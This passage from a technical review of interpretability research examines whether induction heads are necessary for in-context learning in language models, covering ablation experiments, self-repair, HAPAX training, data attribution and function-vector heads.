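To find the communities, Wang calculated how strongly each head's weights could read from each earlier head's output, using the composition score that Elhage and colleagues introduced. He linked pairs with unusually high scores for heads that far apart, and a clustering algorithm divided the heads into groups. He then ablated the group that contained most or all of the five induction heads:

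| Model | Community / all heads | Five heads | Community without them | Whole community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 / 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-2-medium | 47 / 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% |
| GPT-2-large | 184 / 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 / 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 / 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 / 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% |

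The last three columns give the share of the gain destroyed. A figure above 100% means the model predicted the repeated block worse than the first one.

GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large lost very little without their five strongest induction heads. Size alone can't explain this, since Pythia-2.8B has more heads than either and lost 41.3%. Wang chose the heads by where they attend, so in some models other heads may do more of the copying.

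The small percentages also understate the damage. In GPT-2-large, removing the five heads raised the loss on the repeated block from 0.24 to 0.59 nats and lowered the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token from about 79% to 55%. In GPT-2 small, the loss rose much more, to 7.65 nats, and that probability fell from about 81% to 0.05%.

The rest of a community is not just a set of spare induction heads either. In GPT-2 small, it includes L4H11, a previous-token head whose output the induction heads are well placed to read. Wang split the 25 remaining heads further:

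| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Gain destroyed |
|---|---|
| L4H11 | 1.9% |
| The other 24 | 13.5% |
| All 25 | 72.9% |

Removing both parts together does almost five times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Either part can apparently compensate for much of the other's loss, which fits Singh and colleagues' finding that one induction head can use several previous-token heads.

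The five induction heads and the other 25 show the opposite pattern. The effects of removing each group separately add up to 133.7%, well above the 94.7% from removing the whole community. This would happen if the two groups performed successive steps, since breaking either step disrupts the same copying. A network can therefore have spare heads for a step and still depend on every step.

### Why matched controls run out

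These results need controls because removing many heads could harm any ability. The usual control removes the same number of randomly chosen heads from each layer. In GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, removing random heads eliminated only 2–3% of the gain, so the communities in these models clearly matter more than random heads.

This comparison fails for larger communities. If a community contains 20 of a layer's 32 heads, only 12 others remain, so a control of 20 must include at least eight of the community's heads. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains more than half the heads in 17 layers. The layer-matched control for that model shared 222 of its 443 heads with the community, and removing those 443 heads eliminated 90.5% of the gain, almost as much as removing the whole community.

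Wang therefore also drew controls of the same size from outside the community, without matching the layers. In Pythia-2.8B, removing 443 of the 581 other heads destroyed only 2.9% of the gain, which suggests that the heads outside the community contribute little to copying. But because the layers differ, this comparison can't separate the importance of particular heads from that of their layers.

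In GPT-2-large, removing the community raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats and worsened predictions on the first block, so the damage wasn't specific to induction. Both kinds of control destroyed at least 20% of the gain. In GPT-Neo-125M, they destroyed 63.5% and 97.1% of it, and Wang treats that model as a warning rather than evidence.

The clearest comparison is therefore GPT-2-medium, where removing the five strongest heads reduced the gain by 4.7%, compared with 75.4% for the rest of the community and about 2% for random heads. Something evidently compensates for the loss of the five heads, but this test doesn't show whether it is additive redundancy or self-repair.

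### Backup or standing opposition?

Researchers discovered self-repair by ablating a component and looking for others whose contribution changed. Researchers studying how GPT-2 small chooses between two names found heads that seemed to step in as backups. McGrath and colleagues (2023) then found that when they ablated a layer in the language model Chinchilla 7B, other layers compensated, which they named the Hydra effect. They also found late MLPs that normally suppress the model's top prediction.

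Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed part of self-repair to LayerNorm, whose rescaling can amplify what remains after an ablation, and part to a few neurons. They concluded that the process is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. In an October preprint, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree, arguing that much apparent repair comes from components that already oppose the ablated one in the intact network.

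Suppose that a head adds 4 logits to the correct answer and a later component, responding to that head's signal, subtracts 1. The total is 3. If we remove the head's signal, the later component subtracts nothing, and the total falls to 0. The later component follows the same rule in both cases and no backup switches on, but because the total drops by 3 rather than 4, the network seems to have repaired a quarter of the damage.

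To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually instead of removing it. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers set these neurons to values between the ones they take on the two statements of a pair, and measured how much each later component contributed. Within the normal range, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

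$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

λ is the strength of the main signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway between the two statements, and −1 when the neuron has the value from the opposite statement. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the main signal falls. A dormant backup's contribution should stay flat until the signal is low enough, and then rise.

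Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to responses at three signal strengths also predicted responses at two held-out strengths, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. Ahmad and colleagues selected components that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the share of counterweights may be very different elsewhere in the models.

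Most of these components were MLP neurons. The researchers could test ten attention heads on the name-choosing task in GPT-2 small, and seven followed the straight-line rule. All seven were counterweights, including heads others had described as backups. This is the most direct evidence about attention heads, but it comes from one task in one small model and doesn't cover the other three heads.

LayerNorm's rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes the researchers checked. However, their experiments mostly moved a signal towards its opposite value, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting a head does, so the rescaling could matter more in ordinary ablations.

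### When ablation leaves the normal range

The same experiments reveal a problem with ablation itself. Setting an activation to zero doesn't necessarily remove its signal. For any replacement value *v*, Ahmad and colleagues calculate the resulting signal strength as

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}$$

where *a* is the activation on the current prompt, *a′* is the activation on its partner, and *m* is their midpoint. As an invented example, suppose that a neuron's activation is 10 on a true statement and 6 on its false partner. The signal disappears at 8. Setting the neuron to zero gives a strength of −4 on the true statement, far beyond the value for the opposite answer. On the false statement it gives +4, so the ablation makes the original signal four times as strong.

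Mean ablation is safer on average, but not for every pair. Suppose the two statements in another pair have activations of 8.1 and 7.9, while the average over all prompts is 9. Replacing 8.1 with 9 gives a strength of 10, even though 9 is an ordinary value for the neuron, because even a small shift is large compared with the difference between the two activations.

The straight-line rule holds only for strengths between −1 and 1, and the response levels off beyond −1. Outside that range, a zero ablation can therefore remove a signal and add a strong artificial one at the same time. Xu set head outputs to zero in the three billion-parameter models, so those results call for caution. Wang used averages instead, which keeps the constant part of each head's output, but the average isn't guaranteed to be neutral for every prompt.

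### Telling the kinds of compensation apart

Evidence for additive redundancy is clearest in the few-shot network, where parallel heads lower the loss together and no later attention layer can respond to a head's removal. None of the language-model studies shows it as directly. The small loss from removing five heads in GPT-2-medium is consistent with additive redundancy, but those heads sit in layers 7 to 18 of 24, so later heads could have changed their output in response. The substitution for L4H11 in GPT-2 small is just as ambiguous.

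The evidence for self-repair is stronger, but it comes from other tasks. Gong and colleagues confirmed backups in GPT-2 small by holding later outputs fixed. The counterweights reported by Ahmad and colleagues also change their contribution while the weights stay the same, so they count as self-repair in the sense used here, even if the opposition was there before the ablation. They cast doubt on the idea that the network detects damage and activates a replacement.

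The turnover that Xu found happened as the weights changed during ordinary training. No one had removed a head, so it isn't compensation for an ablation. It resembles relearning in that new heads take on an old function, but the old heads may have weakened either before or after the new ones appeared.

A graded version of the experiment by Wang could separate the possibilities. Researchers could take two sequences in which different tokens follow the first A, and gradually move one induction head's output from its value on one sequence to its value on the other. They would then measure what later induction heads add to the logits:

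| What a later head does as the first head's signal weakens | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Its contribution stays the same | Additive redundancy |
| Its contribution rises steadily | Standing opposition |
| Its contribution stays flat, then rises | A dormant backup |

Turnover would complicate ablating induction heads during training. If researchers retrained OLMoE without the four induction heads it has at the end, three of the five heads it first used would remain. The model could then form its early circuit much as before, so the experiment would provide little evidence about whether induction needs those heads to emerge.

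## Whether in-context learning needs induction heads to form

The 2024 few-shot task can be solved only by matching and copying, so removing every induction head must destroy in-context learning on that task. Language models can also learn from context without copying. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which appears nowhere in the prompt. The examples show which task to perform, and the answer comes from the model's weights.

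Researchers call a task extractive if its answer is in the prompt and abstractive if it is not. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which would include abstractive tasks. One way to test this is to suppress induction during training and see whether the model does worse on abstractive tasks. So far, researchers have done this by changing the loss or the data, without ablating any heads.

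### Training without a reward for copying

HAPAX is a training method from *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, which first appeared in November 2025. (The figures below come from a later version.) Its name comes from "hapax legomenon", a word that occurs only once in a text. The method counts the loss only at positions where the current token and the one before it form a new pair:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t\in U}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

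*U* is the set of those positions. If "Mrs Dursley" appears twice, the second "Dursley" stays in the model's input, but the model's prediction of it doesn't count toward the loss. This rule removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

The researchers trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same data, one with HAPAX and one normally. To test copying, they showed each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the normal model's. This wasn't just an effect of less training. A third model, which ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, copied correctly 93.5% of the time after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

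In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads abruptly reached a prefix-matching score above 80%. Only one head did in the HAPAX model, and it took about 1,800 steps. In two further pairs of runs, normal training produced 8 and 9 such heads, while HAPAX training produced 1 and 2. Many of the remaining heads also stopped copying what they attended to. Six of the ten highest-scoring HAPAX heads made the correct token less likely, compared with two of the top ten in the normal model.

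Extractive tasks suffered badly. Accuracy at picking the first of five listed words, for example, fell from 95.6% to 17.1%. Abstractive tasks did not suffer in the same way. The table shows average accuracy with five examples in the prompt:

| Abstractive tasks | Normal, 1B | HAPAX, 1B | Normal, 2.8B | HAPAX, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| All 34, with the answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% | 18.4% | 30.3% |
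| Four on word forms and meanings | 30.3% | 39.8% | 36.1% | 41.8% |
| Eight on translating words | 4.3% | 6.1% | 9.6% | 13.3% |

The second row, which looks like the best result for HAPAX, is the least fair comparison. The sentiment task has two labels, so when the answer is kept out of the examples, all five carry the wrong label. The larger HAPAX model got 86.7% of these right. When the answer could appear in the examples, it got 28.8% right, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. It seems to have learned to avoid words it has already seen, which is a natural result of never being rewarded for repeating a pair.

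The last two rows are more informative because answers to these tasks rarely repeat. Even there, part of the HAPAX model's advantage may come from making fewer copying mistakes, not from learning the task better. But the models learned from the prompt, since performance on most tasks was better with five examples than with one.

HAPAX did not delay abstractive learning either. With the answer kept out of the examples, both kinds of model in the two further pairs of runs scored below 3% until step 3,000 and then improved together. Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, had already peaked in the normal models at about step 1,600, but in the HAPAX models it stayed near zero and later turned negative.

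The researchers then recalculated this measure using only texts in which copying could predict neither token. The normal model's sudden rise disappeared, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. Olsson and colleagues' measure therefore mostly reflects copying, and its jump during the phase change is weak evidence of how well a model does abstractive tasks.

HAPAX weakens induction but doesn't eliminate it. Some may survive because models also need information about the preceding token for other purposes, such as assembling words from pieces, and later heads can then match on it. To test this, the researchers inserted the output of a layer with a previous-token head from a partly trained model into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the top five at the end of normal training. Random starting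 weights thus seem to make certain heads more likely to become induction heads in language models too, as they did with Head 3 in the few-shot network.

A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored pairs of tokens that merely resembled earlier ones. It cut copying accuracy by 89%, but average accuracy on abstractive tasks also fell, to 10.9%. Because this version left 52.5% of the tokens out of the loss, the decline on abstractive tasks could be due to lost training signal as much as to lost induction. The resulting model still named capital cities about as well as the normal model (29.1% against 29.6%).

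### Giving the model more practice at induction

If induction heads limit in-context learning, more practice at induction should improve it. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* tests this in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. The researchers mixed short synthetic sequences into natural text. Each sequence had 20 random tokens, a space, and the same tokens again in the same or reverse order. At the start of training, such a sequence preceded half of the natural examples, and this share fell steadily to zero. All models of the same size trained for the same number of steps, so the synthetic sequences displaced some natural text.

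The extra practice did not improve in-context learning. On 14 standard benchmarks, the 1B model trained on a mix of forward and reversed sequences averaged 24.3%, compared with 24.2% for the model trained only on natural text. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the natural-text model was clearly the best at 1B, while the smaller models differed little.

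The synthetic data increased induction-head activity less reliably than the abstract states. In the two smaller models, induction heads appeared two or three layers lower in the network. ("Earlier" in this study refers to layers, not training time.) But at 1B, the natural-text model had higher peaks in the early layers, and 12 of its selected heads had positive induction scores, compared with 6 in the model trained with forward copying. Because induction was no stronger with the synthetic data at 1B, the results at that size can't show that stronger induction fails to help.

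The researchers also ablated the strongest induction heads, in effect one in each layer, and compared this with removing the same number of random heads. The table gives the relative change in average score on the 19 simple tasks. The last column subtracts the effect of the random heads:

| Model | Training data | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
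| 0.13B | Natural text | −22.6% | +17.0% | −39.6 |
| 0.13B | With forward copying | −4.9% | +7.3% | −12.2 |
| 0.5B | Natural text | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.4 |
| 0.5B | With forward copying | −10.3% | +3.8% | −14.1 |
| 1B | Natural text | −19.5% | −4.0% | −15.5 |
| 1B | With forward copying | −14.5% | −2.6% | −11.9 |

The researchers conclude that training on natural text makes a model depend more on a few induction heads, while training on synthetic copying spreads copying across redundant heads. The raw results fit this conclusion at every model size, but after subtracting the effect of removing random heads, the order reverses at 0.5B. The measurements are also noisy, since removing random heads at 0.13B raised the score by 17%. The safer conclusion is that more practice at copying did not clearly make induction heads more necessary.

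Training on less natural text may also explain some of the results. At 1B, perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) was 14.9 with synthetic data and 14.1 without it.

### When the examples arrive and which ones matter

The synthetic sequences were most frequent at the start of training, which may have been the wrong time. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, first released in October 2025, extra weight on induction examples helped only at certain stages of training. The model had three million parameters, and the researchers multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during one 500-step window per run. All runs had the same starting weights and data order, so they differed only in the timing of that window.

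In the unmodified run, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. The helpful windows made them form earlier, in some cases at about step 5,000. Only the two earliest windows, which ended by step 1,500, were harmful. A window starting at step 2,000 barely changed when the heads formed.

The researchers could predict this pattern from the unmodified run. They made small random changes to the weights at each checkpoint and measured whether the losses on different induction tokens rose and fell together. Early in training, the losses moved together only weakly or even moved in opposite directions, so learning one example could interfere with learning another. Putting extra weight on induction tokens helped once their losses moved together more strongly. The experiment measured how induction heads formed but not how well the model performed on in-context tasks, so it doesn't show whether that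 performance improves.

Instead of weighting all induction tokens equally, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training examples that matter most for a particular head. Their paper came out in January 2026 and has since appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. For each training example *z*, they estimated

$$I(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_h}L(z)^{\top}H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h}f$$

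θ denotes the weights of head *h*, *f* measures how well the head performs its function, and *H* describes the curvature of the loss around the current weights. The result approximates how much *f* would change if the training example *z* counted slightly more in training. Testing this directly would require retraining the model for every example.

Chen and colleagues then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period when induction heads form. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the formation of the heads, and repeating those examples sped it up. Removing or repeating random examples had almost no effect. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive text, such as LaTeX, XML and strings of meaningless repeated characters.

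However, no small set of examples was indispensable. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the influential examples, and they kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the window. Influential examples from earlier or later in the training data also worked when moved into that window. This is compatible with the timing experiment, since the effect seems to depend on when the model sees an example, not on the example's original position in the data.

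Examples chosen for one induction head affected the other induction heads about ten times as strongly as they affected heads of other kinds. Changing the data strengthens or weakens the duplicate heads together, so it can't replace ablation for studying redundancy.

Data changes that strengthened induction heads also improved the measure of in-context learning, and changes that weakened the heads made it worse. Chen and colleagues present this as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. But they measured in-context learning with a version of the loss comparison between early and late tokens, which the HAPAX results show depends mostly on copying. Their result supports a link between induction heads and copying from context, but doesn't establish whether the heads support abstractive tasks.

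### Heads that carry the task

Abstractive tasks seem to depend more on function-vector heads than on induction heads. A few of these heads extract a function vector, a compact representation of a task such as "give the capital", from the examples in the prompt. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make it perform the task without any examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

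To find function-vector heads, they first recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples and inserted that average output into the model. A head's score is how much this raises the probability of the correct answer *y*:

$$S(h)=p(y\mid\tilde P,\;h:=\bar h)-p(y\mid\tilde P)$$

Here *P̃* is the prompt with shuffled answers and *h̄* is the average output. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by this score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, so the two functions are related.

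Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, replacing each with its average output, and tested the models on 19 tasks. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap grew with model size. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads but keeping the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads but keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy greatly. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

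In models with more than 345 million parameters, the ranking reversed for the loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens, with the removal of induction heads doing more damage. This agrees with the HAPAX result that this measure reflects copying.

This comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads because the researchers selected them by their effect on few-shot tasks (though not the tasks in the final test), but selected induction heads by where they attend in random text. A head that attends to the right token may not copy it, as HAPAX shows. Other heads may also have compensated for the missing induction heads, although that is less likely when 20% of a model's heads are removed.

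Ablating heads in the finished model also can't show whether induction heads were needed earlier in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, then gradually lost that behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. Becoming a function-vector head is therefore another possible outcome for induction heads that fade, besides those that Xu found.

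They offer two explanations. Learning induction first may make the more complex function easier to learn. Or a head may take on several functions at once, and its induction score falls because it also attends to other things. They prefer the first explanation, since removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage. But some function-vector heads didn't behave like induction heads at any checkpoint, so not every head needs to go through that stage itself.

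Feucht and colleagues' 2025 paper *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes induction heads that copy single tokens from ones that copy whole words or concepts. Token-level heads are essential for copying nonsense exactly, while concept-level heads matter for tasks such as translating words. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the token-level heads, models tended to paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied word for word. Most tests in the preceding studies used random tokens, so they reveal only token-level copying.

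HAPAX leaves the concept-level route largely intact. Concept-level heads scored similarly with and without it, function-vector heads still formed, and removing them still harmed performance on abstractive tasks.

### Main mechanism, one route or an early stage?

The evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning is strongest for copying. Ablating them in small attention-only models removes almost all of the measured in-context learning, and suppressing them with HAPAX ruins performance on most extractive tasks. There is also some evidence from abstract pattern tasks, where Crosbie and Shutova reduced the benefit of few-shot examples by up to about 32% by removing a small fraction of induction heads, according to *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results partly to heads that act as both induction heads and function-vector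 heads, because the effect nearly vanished in larger models when they left the top function-vector heads intact.

The evidence suggests that induction is only one route to in-context learning on abstractive tasks. HAPAX is the most important experiment here because it intervenes during training. Its model had one strong induction head, compared with 12 in the baseline, and showed no abrupt phase change, but it learned these tasks about as well as the baseline and at about the same time.

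This also counts against the strongest version of the stepping-stone theory, in which function-vector heads can form only after a full set of induction heads. A weaker version is still possible, since the HAPAX models could still copy to some extent, and a little induction may be enough for function-vector heads to start forming. Induction heads could also help in-context learning without being necessary for it. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads formed.

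These abstractive tests are all fairly simple, and average accuracy was low even in the larger HAPAX models. Tasks that combine copying with reasoning may depend on induction in ways that tasks like naming capitals don't.

### What ablating heads during language-model training would add

Ablating heads throughout training would leave the data and the loss function unchanged. This would avoid the two main problems in interpreting HAPAX, which are that the model loses training signal and has a reason to avoid repetition. Compute is no longer a serious obstacle at this scale, since each 1B-parameter model in the HAPAX study took three days to train on eight A100 GPUs.

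The harder problem is that models learn to work around the intervention. Before settling on HAPAX, its developers tried to suppress induction heads directly. When they penalised attention to the token after an earlier match, the model learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position and kept copying. In a 160-million-parameter model, they reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3, but the model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual. When they also reset the optimizer's stored information about those heads, training got stuck.

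Switching off only the heads that normally become induction heads would therefore probably lead others to replace them, as happened with the previous-token heads in the 2025 few-shot network. The experiment would still be useful because it would show how much spare capacity a language model has and whether replacement delays learning of abstractive tasks. To test whether a model can do without induction altogether, researchers would have to switch off each new induction head as it appears and keep it off. In a control run, they could switch off the same number of other heads in the same layers at the same steps.

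Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing the stepping-stone theory by removing induction heads during training and seeing how function-vector heads develop. But if some of the removed heads would later have become function-vector heads, function-vector heads might develop poorly simply because those heads were missing. Researchers could instead clamp the heads' attention patterns so that they cannot match the current token to its earlier occurrences, then release them at around step 16,000, when function-vector heads normally emerge in Pythia. If the released heads became function-vector heads without first becoming induction heads, they would not have needed the induction stage. If they became induction heads first, even that late in training, that would be much stronger evidence for the theory than the order in which the two kinds of head appear in an ordinary run.
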